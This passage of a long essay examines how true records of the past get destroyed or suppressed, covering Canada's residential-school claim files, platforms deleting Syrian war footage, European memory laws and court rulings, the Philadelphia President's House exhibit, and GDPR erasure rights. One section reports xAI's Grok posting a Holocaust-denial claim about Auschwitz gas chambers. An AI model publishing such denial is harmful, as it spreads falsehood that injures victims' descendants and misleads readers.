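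According to the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *Statement on Survivor Testimony and Independent Assessment Process (IAP) Records*, the 15-year period ends in September 2027, only about ten years after the 2017 judgment. The exact date is 19 September, because the period runs from the deadline for filing claims, 19 September 2012. Only applications, transcripts and recordings of testimony, and decisions are kept until then; medical and employment records were destroyed after each claim ended. Testimony that survivors gave to the truth commission isn't affected, and the centre holds more than 7,000 such statements.

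Until the deadline, survivors can request a copy of their file, send the file to the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, do both, or do nothing, in which case the file is destroyed. The centre's *IAP/ADR Records* describes two levels of access for preserved files. Under restricted access, the public never sees identifying information, and researchers see it only under strict conditions. Under open access, the centre may share the file, including the survivor's name, as it sees fit. Survivors can withdraw a file later, but the centre warns that information from an open file may already be public by then. A model may also have learned it, as in Dorian's case.

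### Files of the dead

If a survivor died without choosing, their file will be destroyed by default. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation states that a file will be permanently destroyed unless the survivor chooses preservation "on their own behalf". The United Church of Canada tells survivors that nobody else in their family or community can decide for them, so children can't save a dead parent's testimony, even if the parent would have wanted them to have it. The Supreme Court acknowledged that its order might go against the wishes of people who died before anyone offered them the choice.

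There is a serious case for this rule. Frogner told the senators that some survivors don't want even their own relatives to see their files. If a daughter could claim her father's testimony, the secrecy he relied on would end with his death. Yet descendants may also have a strong interest in the truth. In *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?*, Walker (2026) describes growing up with a violent father and learning years later that a priest had abused him at a residential school, which gave her some empathy for a man she had kept at a distance. Sealing the files would at least leave room for a later compromise between the two interests, while destroying them would permanently deny families access.

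### The notice programme

A rule that treats silence as a choice is fair only if people know they have a choice. The Supreme Court urged that claimants be notified without delay, so that the wishes of as many as possible could be followed. It left the job to the chief adjudicator, because giving the truth commission or the national centre the claimants' contact information would itself have breached confidentiality.

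The same concern then limited the programme. *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction* (Walker, 2026) reconstructs what happened from court documents. The psychologist Ingrid Söchting warned that a notice could retraumatise survivors and recommended telling them in person as far as possible. She thought an envelope with a form to sign might remind them of the coercion behind earlier land claims and treaties. The first plan included more than 50 community gatherings with health workers present. Officials dropped the gatherings because of confidentiality and cost, and Perell didn't consider them valuable or necessary.

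The programme relied mostly on advertising. Between January and April 2019, it placed notices on television, radio and websites and in newspapers, and sent information packages to 1,200 organisations, such as band offices and prisons. It later approached local media in Indigenous languages. Only 34 survivors, all living outside Canada, received letters. The programme's website is still online, but nobody has updated it since 2019. Walker has a family stake in the subject and works on a project that collects records of the schools, but the programme's limits are documented.

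*Feds launch new IAP notice program* (Walker, 2026) reports that only 109 survivors, fewer than three in a thousand, had preserved their files by 26 November 2026. The national centre says it has received fewer than 100 transfers. The figures may differ because survivors can also keep a copy privately. The government has just announced a new campaign with radio and online advertising and more packages for communities, but it again includes no direct contact with survivors in Canada.

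The number could mean that almost everyone wants destruction, as Keating's account would suggest. It could also mean that most survivors never heard of the choice, found it too painful to think about, or died. A count of forms can't distinguish between these explanations, and the order treats them all alike. If the files stayed sealed by default and survivors had to ask for destruction, the result would probably be very different, but it wouldn't show what survivors want either.

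Some of the people who wanted the records destroyed are now reconsidering. Walker reports that Chief Rosanne Casimir of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc has drafted a resolution for the Assembly of First Nations to withdraw its earlier support for destruction, on the grounds that circumstances have changed because the files may contain information about missing children and unmarked graves. Chiefs are due to consider the resolution at their assembly on 6–10 December 2026, and it needs 60 percent of the vote. If it passes, the Assembly will still have to persuade the parties to seek a change in the deadline. If the deadline stands, a private company will destroy the records, McLeod (2026) reports in *Clock ticks down on destruction of records documenting residential school abuses*.

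Canada did well on most of the six tests. The order was based on a negotiated settlement, the courts heard from the main interested parties and gave public reasons, and two levels of appeal reviewed the decision. Canada did badly on notice and will fail on reversibility. The order is also more final than anything a developer can do to a model, because once the last copy of an IAP file is gone, nobody will be able to consult it or train a later model on it.

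Frogner told the senators that the national centre has proposed using AI to transcribe millions of handwritten pages, many of them in old missionary French. He put the accuracy at about 98 percent. If that refers to individual characters, a page of 2,000 characters would still contain about 40 mistakes, and a single wrong letter in a name could prevent a family from finding a child's records. The project could make the archive far more useful if readers can check the transcripts against the scans. But agreement to transcribe a record for people who have permission to read it shouldn't count as agreement to train a public chatbot on it.

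### War footage that platforms deleted

The Canadian courts argued for years before setting a date for destroying records, whereas social media companies have removed evidence of atrocities within minutes, often without human review. During the war in Syria, activists and bystanders uploaded enormous amounts of video, including footage of the aftermath of air strikes on homes and hospitals. Many used YouTube as their archive because keeping footage at home was dangerous and their equipment could be lost in another strike.

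In 2017, under pressure to remove terrorist propaganda, YouTube expanded its use of machine learning to find extremist videos. Syrian monitoring groups soon reported that videos and whole channels had disappeared. Such footage is hard to classify automatically because the same shot of an execution can be propaganda on one channel and evidence on another. YouTube restored some of the material after complaints, but uploaders who had died, fled or lost access to their accounts could not complain.

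For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content that its own reports had cited and found that 619, or 11 percent, were gone. The Syrian Archive, a group that copies and verifies such footage, estimated that 21 percent of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued were no longer available by June 2020. Some uploaders may have deleted their own videos, so the second figure probably overstates what YouTube removed. But both counts omit material that disappeared before anyone found it, and investigators may never learn of videos that software blocks on upload.

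These losses can affect trials. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, relying heavily on videos of killings that had circulated on social media. If a platform had deleted every copy first, the prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

Human Rights Watch has called for an independent mechanism to preserve records of atrocity that platforms take down. *Digital Lockers* (2021), by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, examined several ways to build such an archive. Governments could compel platforms to hand over what they remove, platforms could do so voluntarily, or independent groups could continue to collect copies themselves. The last option requires no company's permission, but collectors have to find each video before the platform's software removes it, and only the platforms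 can supply the videos that nobody else saw.

A platform can have good reasons not to show an execution to teenagers, and a repository like this lets it remove the video without destroying the only copy. But the prisoner in the video never agreed to be in an archive, and unlike a Canadian survivor, he often can't be asked. Deciding who should hold the footage is just as difficult. Footage of a protest may prove that soldiers fired on a crowd, but it also shows the faces of the people who were there, and a repository under government control could put them in danger. Whoever runs it needs enough independence to refuse a police request and enough accountability that a company or a warring party can't quietly empty it.

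## What happens when governments legislate about the past?

Some governments have used memory laws to punish people for accurate accounts of the past. Such a law can make it dangerous to repeat what an archive contains about a massacre, even if the archive keeps every page. In principle, memory laws still meet several of the six tests better than a developer's filter does, because a parliament has a mandate, publishes its decisions and leaves disputes to the courts.

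### Four kinds of law

*Introduction to the Special Section 'Memory Laws and the Rule of Law'* (Wójcik and Rhein-Fischer, 2024) distinguishes explicit memory laws from "quasi-memory laws". Explicit memory laws contain an account of the past and often a penalty for contradicting it. Quasi-memory laws are ordinary rules, such as those on defamation, that someone applies to a dispute about history. Some explicit laws punish denial, some protect a nation's reputation, and others declare something about the past without punishing anyone.

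France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to publicly contest the existence of crimes against humanity, as the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal defined them. The act covers only crimes committed by members of an organisation that the tribunal declared criminal, or by people whom a French or international court convicted of such crimes. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

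In 2018, Poland amended the law on its Institute of National Remembrance to protect the nation's reputation. The amendment made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to publicly attribute Nazi Germany's crimes to the Polish nation or state "contrary to the facts". The government's grievance was understandable, because foreign journalists and politicians had often written of "Polish death camps" when they meant German camps in occupied Poland. But prosecutors could also have used the wording against people who described how Poles betrayed or killed their Jewish neighbours. The amendment exempted scholars and artists, but not journalists or schoolteachers. After protests from Israel and the United States, parliament repealed the criminal penalties in June 2018, less than four months after they took effect. It kept a provision that lets the Institute and private organisations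 sue over damage to Poland's good name.

Russia's criminal code has contained an article on the "rehabilitation of Nazism" since 2014. Much like the Gayssot Act, it forbids denying facts established at Nuremberg, but it also forbids spreading knowingly false information about the Soviet Union's conduct in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, 200,000 roubles for sharing a text which stated that Germany and the Soviet Union had jointly attacked Poland in September 1939. Both armies did invade Poland that month, after their governments had secretly agreed to divide it, but Russia's Supreme Court upheld the fine. In 2021 Russia also banned publicly equating the Soviet Union's role in the war with Germany's.

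A declaration can be as short as the French law of January 2001, which consists of the statement that France publicly recognises the Armenian genocide of 1915. Another French law, passed that May, recognises the slave trade and slavery as crimes against humanity. *Owning the Past* (Nußberger and Rhein-Fischer, 2025) summarises a comparison by the legal scholar Uladzislau Belavusau, who prefers the Dutch approach to the colonial past, in which ministers and the royal family make symbolic gestures and parliament passes no law. He considers this more flexible and less likely to frighten people into silence. A French case from 2005 supports him. A campaign group sued the historian Olivier Pétré-Grenouilleau after he said in an interview that the slave trade wasn't a genocide. It relied on the law of May 2001, although that law doesn't make such a statement a crime, and later dropped the case.

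Defamation law can serve the same purpose as a memory law but is harder to recognise as one. Under Turkey's criminal code, publicly denigrating the Turkish nation or state carries up to two years in prison. In 2005 a court convicted the Armenian-Turkish editor Hrant Dink of denigrating "Turkishness", as the offence then read, for an article on Armenian identity, and in 2007 a nationalist shot him dead.

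In Poland, the niece of a wartime village head sued the Holocaust historians Barbara Engelking and Jan Grabowski, whose book reported that her uncle had shared responsibility for the deaths of Jews. Her case relied on ordinary rules about personal rights and was supported by an organisation that campaigns for Poland's reputation. Wójcik and Rhein-Fischer describe such organisations as a government's proxies. A Warsaw court ordered the historians to apologise in February 2021, and an appeal court overturned the order six months later. The niece may well have cared about her uncle's name for its own sake, but the prospect of years in court over one paragraph gives a historian a reason to leave it out.

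### Should a state ever punish denial?

In 1994, the German Constitutional Court made one of the best arguments for banning Holocaust denial. The authorities in Munich had allowed a far-right meeting with the British Holocaust denier David Irving only on condition that nobody denied the persecution of the Jews. The court upheld the condition. It reasoned that free speech protects opinions, and protects factual claims as far as they help people form opinions, but that claims proven false don't help people do this. It also adopted an earlier ruling that the dignity of Jews living in Germany includes having other people acknowledge the persecution, so anyone who denies it continues the discrimination.

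Robert Badinter, a former French justice minister, defended the Gayssot Act on narrower grounds. He argued that parliament was only protecting the judgment of a tribunal that included a French judge and had established the crimes after hearing the evidence and the defence. He opposed a later bill to punish denial of the Armenian genocide because no such tribunal had ruled on it. France's Constitutional Council struck down the resulting law in 2012.

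Some opponents of laws that define historical truth had strong reasons to hate Holocaust denial. In December 2005, nineteen French historians and writers published *Liberté pour l'histoire* ("Freedom for History"), which argued that in a free state neither parliament nor the courts should define historical truth. They wanted to repeal provisions of four laws, including the Gayssot Act. One signatory, Pierre Vidal-Naquet, had lost both parents at Auschwitz and had spent years refuting deniers in print.

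Their best evidence was the order in which the laws appeared. In 1990 parliament protected a judgment about crimes within living memory. By 2001 it was classifying events that began in the fifteenth century. In February 2005 it told schools to recognise the "positive role" of the French presence overseas, especially in North Africa. The government removed that clause a year later.

The Nazi-hunter Serge Klarsfeld, the film-maker Claude Lanzmann and others replied that the historians had lumped together very different laws. They asked which historian the Gayssot Act had kept from studying the Holocaust. This is a good defence of that Act, but it doesn't address the worry that one memory law makes the next easier to pass. The Act also failed to silence determined deniers such as Robert Faurisson, who was convicted under it in 1991 but went on denying the gas chambers until he died in 2018.

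Badinter's condition looks like the most useful limit because it leaves fact-finding to a court that has heard both sides, but it excludes most atrocities. If the one court file on Selvany ended without a conviction, a law on the French model would not cover the 140 deaths there. A government can also keep the reference to Nuremberg and add a clause of its own, as Russia did.

### How the European Court of Human Rights judges such laws

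The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict speech only if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights applied this test to genocide denial in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Doğu Perinçek, the leader of a small Turkish party, had told audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was "an international lie". He accepted that massacres and deportations had happened but denied that they amounted to genocide. A Swiss court convicted him of racial discrimination and gave him a suspended penalty and a fine.

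The judges accepted that the conviction had a basis in law and that it aimed to protect the dignity of Armenians. They then had to decide whether it was necessary, which meant weighing Perinçek's freedom of expression against the Armenians' right to respect for their private life, including their identity as a group. They considered seven factors:

- **The statements.** They concerned a matter of public interest, and Perinçek hadn't called for hatred or violence against Armenians.
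- **The context.** Switzerland had no direct link with the events of 1915, ninety years had passed, and relations between Turks and Armenians there were not especially tense.
- **The effect on Armenians.** The statements hurt people, but not so severely that the state had to respond with criminal law.
- **Other countries' laws.** They varied widely, and Switzerland's was among the strictest.
- **International law.** No treaty obliged Switzerland to punish such statements.
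- **The Swiss courts' reasons.** They seemed to have punished Perinçek simply for disagreeing with the prevailing view in Switzerland.
- **The penalty.** A criminal conviction is a serious measure even when the sentence is light.

The Court found, by ten votes to seven, that Switzerland had violated his freedom of expression. It declined to say whether the killings were genocide, because it had no authority to decide that.

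Holocaust deniers regularly lose in the same court. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003) it rejected a complaint against a conviction under the Gayssot Act without weighing such factors, because the Convention doesn't protect people who use their rights to destroy those of others. In *Perinçek* the judges explained that deniers lose mainly because denying the Holocaust in countries that lived through Nazi rule always implies hostility to democracy and to Jews, even if the denier presents it as research, and less because the Holocaust is well established. They also thought such countries have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from the crimes.

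This approach spares judges from ruling on historical facts, which should reassure the French historians. But seven judges dissented, and they considered it self-evident that the Armenians had suffered genocide. To an Armenian, the outcome can easily look like a ranking of victims. Relying on context is also awkward because denying the Armenian genocide probably does the most harm in Turkey, where the state promotes the denial and is least likely to prosecute it. For a chatbot, context would be difficult to assess because the same model answers people in Zurich, Yerevan and Ankara.

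### When the courts lose their independence

In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had fled the Nazis, argued that democracies must be prepared to restrict the rights of movements that want to abolish them. He called this "militant democracy". Gliszczyńska-Grabias extends the idea to history in *Militant Memory and the Rule of Law*. She uses "militant memory" to mean collective memory whose holders actively defend it against what they regard as falsification, for example through a ban on Holocaust denial.

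She thinks the motive is often legitimate, but that any such law makes the state a judge of historical truth. Courts, universities and the press can limit this power while they are independent. Once a government controls them, it can use a law meant to stop lies about the past to enforce its own version. On her account, it can do this without changing the law's wording.

Her main example is Poland between 2015 and 2023, when the Law and Justice party promoted a history of Polish heroism and martyrdom while filling courts with political appointees. Historians who studied crimes by Poles faced legal threats and smear campaigns, and she writes that the 2018 amendment discouraged research even after parliament had softened it. This is plausible, though such fear is hard to measure. The Polish courts' record is mixed. Foreign governments, not Polish judges, brought about the end of the criminal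 penalties, but a Polish appeal court cleared Engelking and Grabowski. Russia is a clearer case of what happens without independent courts, although the law's function didn't change there, because the courts were already weak when parliament passed it.

Independent judges can also bend rules for a cause they share. Under Germany's constitution, a law that limits opinion may not single out one point of view. In 2009 the Constitutional Court conceded that a ban on glorifying Nazi rule did this, but upheld it as a unique exception. Wójcik and Rhein-Fischer mention this departure from established law as a warning, though they regard the court as famously independent and the ban as well intended. They also object to the vague wording of many memory laws, which leaves prosecutors and judges to decide what is forbidden.

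MEMOCRACY, a research project that ran from 2021 to 2025, examined memory laws in Germany, the Baltic states, Hungary, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. Nekoliak, Rhein-Fischer and colleagues, in *The Diversity of Legal Governance of Memory in Europe*, compare its country studies and find that the laws follow each country's own experience, or the version of it that suits the government:

| Country | What its memory laws and policies emphasise |
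|---|---|
| Germany | Several explicit laws on Nazi crimes. Only one also covers the East German dictatorship, and it concerns the teaching of law students. |
| Latvia and Lithuania | Bans on denying both Nazi and Soviet crimes, from 2009 and 2010. |
| Hungary | A ban on denying both Nazi and communist crimes, alongside an official account that plays down the government's collaboration with Germany before 1944. |
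| Ukraine | Soviet crimes and the struggle for independence, with recognition of the 1932–33 famine as genocide in 2006. |
| Russia | Soviet heroism in the war, with little left of early efforts to commemorate Stalin's victims. |

EU law treats denial of Nazi crimes and denial of communist crimes differently. A 2008 decision requires member states to punish denial of Nazi crimes under certain conditions. It also covers other genocides and crimes against humanity, but only if the statement targets a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Communist regimes mostly persecuted political opponents and the wealthy, so the requirement largely excludes denial of their crimes. Eastern European governments tried and failed to have Soviet crimes included.

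Nekoliak and colleagues conclude that Europe's memories differ too much for a single official version, and that discussion between historians would do more for mutual understanding than legislation. They want any memory laws that states do pass to be democratically legitimate, necessary and proportionate. These standards overlap with the tests for a mandate and for removing no more than the aim requires. The standards seem sound, but the governments most likely to abuse a memory law are the least likely to accept them.

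### The President's House in Philadelphia

The Convention mainly limits what a state may forbid other people to say. A government can also change its own account of the past, in museums, schoolbooks and parks, without restricting anyone's speech. The United States has no European-style memory laws, but Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14253*, issued that March, accused a "revisionist movement" of replacing facts with ideology and casting the country's founding in a negative light. Gliszczyńska-Grabias points out that historical revisionism usually means distorting the truth about atrocities, whereas Trump applies the word to people who draw attention to them.

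The order required the Secretary of the Interior to make sure that monuments and markers on the department's land don't "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living" and instead focus on the nation's achievements. One of the sites was the President's House in Philadelphia, where George Washington and John Adams lived as presidents before the capital moved. Washington kept nine enslaved people there over the years. Pennsylvania law freed enslaved people brought into the state once they had stayed six months, so he moved them out and back in before the time was up. One of them, Oney Judge, escaped in 1796 and settled in New Hampshire.

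The city and the National Park Service planned an exhibit on this history together, and it opened in 2010. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *City of Philadelphia v. Doug Burgum* puts the city's contribution to the construction at about $3.5 million. On 22 January 2026, the Park Service took down 34 panels, displays and video exhibits without telling the city beforehand, but it left the nine names carved into a memorial wall.

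The city sued the same day under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision can fail this test because the agency ignored something Congress told it to consider, or because its reasons don't fit the evidence. On 16 February, Judge Rufe (2026) ordered the exhibit restored until the case was decided. The opinion, *City of Philadelphia v. Doug Burgum, et al*, opens with a passage from George Orwell's *1984*.

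Rufe found that the removal was probably arbitrary. The Park Service had admitted the site to a national network commemorating escapes from slavery because of Oney Judge, then removed the panels about her without addressing that earlier decision. It also hadn't consulted the city, which Rufe believed the law required. The executive order didn't justify the removal, because it told officials to act only as "consistent with applicable law".

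A judge can apply this test by deciding whether officials had the authority to act and gave proper reasons, without ruling on whether Washington was a reluctant slaveholder or a ruthless one. That is a much safer power to give a court than defining historical truth. But an agency with better lawyers might have passed the test by consulting the city and writing a careful explanation, and still taken down the same panels. Rufe's comparison with Orwell's Ministry of Truth went further than the legal test.

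The government appealed, arguing that being forced to restore the exhibit violated its freedom of speech and that the city had other ways to promote the history of slavery (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Park Service had begun to restore the exhibit under Rufe's order when the appeals court suspended the requirement to put the rest back.

On 18 June three appeal judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, unanimously cancelled the order. Judge Hardiman (2026), in *City of Philadelphia v. Secretary U.S. Department of Interior*, wrote that the Act covers only certain kinds of "agency action", such as a rule, an order or a licence, and that removing exhibits from a park isn't one of them. The removal also wasn't final, because the Park Service had already designed replacements. The law requiring the city's agreement to changes applies only to Independence Square, a block to the south,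 which the city owns. At the President's House, the city had given the exhibit to the Park Service and waived any claim to it.

The appeal court decided that the city couldn't use this Act to make the Park Service justify itself, so it never considered whether the Park Service had good reasons. Gliszczyńska-Grabias, writing in September, still cites Rufe's decision as an example of an independent court resisting an attempt to silence history, although the appeal judges had overturned it in June. The reversal complicates her argument, because those judges were independent too. A safeguard can also fail because the law doesn't extend it to a particular decision, and a donor who gives an exhibit away may lose any say over it.

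A separate lawsuit failed for a related reason. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The last legal obstacle for the Trump administration's own President's House panels* (2026), the administration had removed at least 50 exhibits from more than 30 sites. A judge in Boston ordered them restored nationwide, but on 2 July an appeal court suspended the order, partly because the conservation groups that had sued couldn't show that the changes harmed them directly. American courts generally require plaintiffs to show a specific harm to themselves, which is difficult when the loss of a park exhibit affects the public as a whole.

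FOX 29 Philadelphia's *Parker rebukes federal government's removal of slavery panels at President's House* (2026) reported that workers took down the original panels again during the night of 14 July, and the new ones went up. 6abc's *Third Circuit denies rehearing in Philadelphia's fight over President's House slavery exhibit* (2026) states that the new panels don't refer to slavery, but this is almost certainly wrong, because Hardiman quotes at length from the replacements that the Park Service had published. They name Oney Judge and the cook Hercules, mention how Washington got around Pennsylvania's six-month residency rule, and call slavery "an odious and pernicious affront" to liberty. They also stress Washington's "discomfort" with slavery and devote much of their space to abolition. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that historians accused them of whitewashing his responsibility. Peggy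 Compton, a volunteer who reads the old panels aloud to visitors at the site, told 6abc that nothing in the new exhibit was inaccurate but that it muted the tension between liberty and slavery.

Hardiman remarked in a footnote that material with no connection to slavery might breach the law on the commemorative network. An empty site would therefore have been easier to challenge than a milder account.

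The removal can still be reversed. The Park Service has stored the panels and kept the designs, and its superintendent estimated that it could make replacements in three weeks for about $20,000. But Rufe's order had also required it to keep the removed items safe, and that requirement ended with the order.

In September the appeal court refused to rehear the case, but the city can still ask the US Supreme Court to hear it. The city's claim that the Park Service broke their agreements is still pending, though Hardiman's opinion already rejects the city's reading of them. WHYY's *Philly activists sue anew over President's House Site slavery exhibit* (2026) reports that two local groups that promote Black history filed another lawsuit on 23 November. They argue that replacing the exhibit was unconstitutional racial discrimination. If they win, a court will have limited the government's choice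 of history because of whom it harmed, which is closer to the reasoning in *Perinçek* than to Rufe's.

### Can a chatbot break a memory law?

China's content rules apply directly to chatbots, but most memory laws were written when every statement had a human author. French prosecutors are now testing one of them on a chatbot. In November 2025 xAI's Grok posted in French on X, Elon Musk's social network, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a claim Holocaust deniers have long made. Two days later the post was still online, with a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. DW reports that Grok later described the post as wrong and deleted, and cited evidence of the murders.

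The Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying comments"* reports that the office added Grok's comments to the case and announced that it would analyse how the AI works. In May 2026 investigating judges took over. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) adds that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Musk had failed to appear for questioning in April and has called the investigation politically motivated. In late August, Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a deputy prosecutor was still calling for him to be placed under formal investigation. The case also concerns sexual deepfakes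 and images of child abuse, so the Auschwitz post may be only a small part of it. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot's output can amount to denial under the Gayssot Act.

Turkey acted faster on a different kind of statement. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot had insulted President Erdoğan and the republic's founder, Kemal Atatürk, whose memory a 1951 law protects. Prosecutors relied on internet law and public order, so the ruling didn't settle who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

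That question is the main obstacle in France too. The Gayssot Act punishes a person who contests the crimes, but it may be that nobody at xAI wrote or even saw the sentence about typhus. The French Human Rights League announced a complaint "against X", which is the platform's name but also the usual French term for an unknown offender. The Yeshiva World's *France Opens Criminal Probe Into Elon Musk's Grok AI Over Holocaust Denial* explains that the wording reflects doubt about who is legally the source of such posts. Prosecutors would have an easier case if they could show that someone at the company had instructed Grok to treat deniers as credible, or had ignored warnings. If the model merely repeated pamphlets from its training data, they might have to argue that a company is responsible for whatever its system publishes.

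The Act also covers only public statements. Grok posted its answer on a social network, where anyone could read it. A chatbot that gives the same answer in a private conversation may not break the law, even if it gives that answer separately to a million users.

Whatever the judges decide, the threat of prosecution gives developers a reason to filter. Blocking the claim about disinfection would be easy to justify, but a crude filter might also block a student who asks how deniers misuse the word, or a museum's explanation of why the claim is false. A developer could go further and drop denial pamphlets from the training data, which would leave the model less able to recognise their arguments. This would barely affect what the model knows about the Holocaust, but a similar filter for Selvany could remove testimony along with denial, because the two use many of the same names and dates.

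The same incentive is more dangerous under a law like Russia's. A developer that wanted to avoid a fine like Luzgin's would have to keep its model from stating that the Soviet Union invaded Poland in 1939. Luzgin could appeal the judgment against him, but users of the filtered model would have no judgment to appeal.

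## When may a person have a true record of the past erased?

In the European Union, data protection law sometimes lets a private person have an accurate record of the past deleted or hidden, because the record is also information about that person. This can happen even if no parliament has passed a law about the event. The leading cases concern a debt, a road accident and a baptism, but the same rules would apply to a retired officer named in one of the newspaper reports on Selvany.

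### From Google Spain to Article 17

In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia printed two short notices about an auction of property that the Spanish state had seized to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González as an owner. Years after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still returned links to the notices, and in 2010 he complained to Spain's data protection authority. The authority rejected his complaint about the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but told Google to stop linking to them.

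Google went to court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU law. Niilo Jääskinen, one of the Court's advisers, recommended a decision largely in Google's favour, but in *Google Spain* (2014) the Court ruled against Google. It held that a search engine is a controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, because it gathers scattered pages into a profile of a person. The search engine must therefore remove a link from the results for someone's name if the information has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive for the purpose of the processing, even if the page is true and lawful. The Court added that the person's rights generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page by that name, unless there is a reason such as the person's role in public life.

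This remedy, delisting, is milder than its popular name, "the right to be forgotten", suggests. If the officer from Selvany had the newspaper report about him delisted, a student who searched for the killings would still find it, but a neighbour who searched for his name would not. But historians often start from a name, so one tracing what the regiment's officers did after the war would lose the most obvious way of finding the report.

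The GDPR replaced the older law in 2018, and its Article 17 applies to controllers of every kind. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds on which a person can demand erasure:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
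- The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Of these grounds, objection is probably the most important for historical material, because it shifts the burden of proof. Once a person objects for reasons related to their own situation, the controller must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds for continuing.

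Article 17 also has five exceptions. A controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for legal claims, or for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. Newspapers rely on the exception for expression. It contains no formula, so someone has to weigh the person's privacy against the value of the publication each time.

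The exception for archives and historical research applies only if erasure would probably make the archive's or researcher's purpose impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one name from a collection of thousands rarely does that. Fifty people could each make a reasonable request to a Selvany archive, and the archive might have to delete most of the names before it could show that the next deletion would cause serious harm. A sensible authority would consider the cumulative effect, but the wording doesn't clearly require it to.

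The GDPR protects only living people, although member states may make their own rules for the dead. The 140 victims and the soldiers who have since died therefore have no right to erasure under it. The survivors who testified and the retired officer do have that right.

### How a request proceeds

The officer first writes to the controller, which might be the search engine, the newspaper or the archive. The controller has a month to respond and can take two more if it tells him. It must decide whether one of the six grounds applies and then whether an exception does. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell him that he can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

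An authority can investigate, order the controller to erase the data and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Either the officer or the controller can challenge the authority's decision in court. The officer can also sue the controller directly. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the Spanish judges did.

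This is a good procedure for him, with reasons, a deadline and two kinds of independent review. But a decision is reviewed only if someone with a right to complain is dissatisfied with it. If the search engine grants his request, he has no reason to complain, and the company has little reason to defend a page that somebody else wrote. The newspaper, the historian who cites the report and the survivors' grandchildren have no part in the decision. The company is supposed to consider the public's interest on their behalf.

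Publishers may not learn that a search engine has delisted their page, but after *Google Spain*, Google began notifying the owners of affected sites. In July 2014 the BBC journalist Robert Peston received such a notice about an old blog post on the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch, and publicly asked why Google had consigned him to oblivion. The request actually concerned someone who had commented under the post. The notice had drawn new attention to the post and led Peston to suspect the wrong man of making the request.

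Later that year, Europe's data protection authorities advised that search engines had no legal basis for routinely telling publishers about delistings. They accepted that a search engine might contact the publisher before deciding an especially difficult case. In 2020 the Swedish authority fined Google 75 million kronor, partly for notifying site owners, who could then move the page to a new address. A court later reduced the fine. The authorities' concern is reasonable, since a notice can defeat the purpose of the request. But a publisher that doesn't know about a delisting can't contest it, for example by pointing out that the person in the article is now standing for parliament.

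There are too many delisting requests for outsiders to scrutinize each one. *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten* (2019), by Bertram and colleagues, most of them at Google, analyzes requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. A thousand requesters, some of them law firms and reputation management companies, made 16 percent of the requests. The total in Google's transparency report has since passed six million addresses, and Google has delisted roughly half of those it has assessed. Outsiders can't tell from these totals whether it chose the right half, because Google publishes only a few short, anonymous examples of its decisions.

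### How controllers use the exceptions

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities contacted almost 8,000 controllers to examine how they handle erasure. Of the 764 that answered, more than half were public bodies, and most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The authorities chose whom to contact in very different ways, and many organisations could decline to answer, so the results don't represent European controllers in general. They are still the best recent evidence on how organisations apply Article 17 outside the famous cases.

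More than a dozen authorities found problems with how controllers used the exceptions. Some controllers applied an exception automatically, without looking at the individual case. Others refused requests because of their "legitimate interest" without properly weighing it against the person's interests. Some kept no record of why they had refused requests, or couldn't say how many they had refused.

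In several of the reported cases, people asked online newspapers and similar outlets to remove articles that contained their full names and photographs. Some outlets cited freedom of expression without documenting that they had weighed the competing interests. They may often have been right to keep the article, but a newspaper that doesn't explain such a decision is in a poor position to complain about unexplained decisions by search engines.

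The European Data Protection Board's findings hardly cover the opposite mistake, which is granting a request that should have been refused under an exception. Authorities mostly learn about erasure from complaints, and people whose requests are granted don't complain. An archive that deletes a record to avoid trouble would therefore look fully compliant in such a survey.

Refusals alone aren't evidence of abuse. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions considered refusals justified overall, and one concluded that most of the complaints it received concerned data the controller could lawfully keep. The recommendations are modest. Controllers should write down their reasons for refusing and involve their legal or compliance staff. For historical records, it would also help to write down the reasons for granting a request, so that a later historian could at least find out why something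 is missing.

### A drunk driver in the newspaper archive

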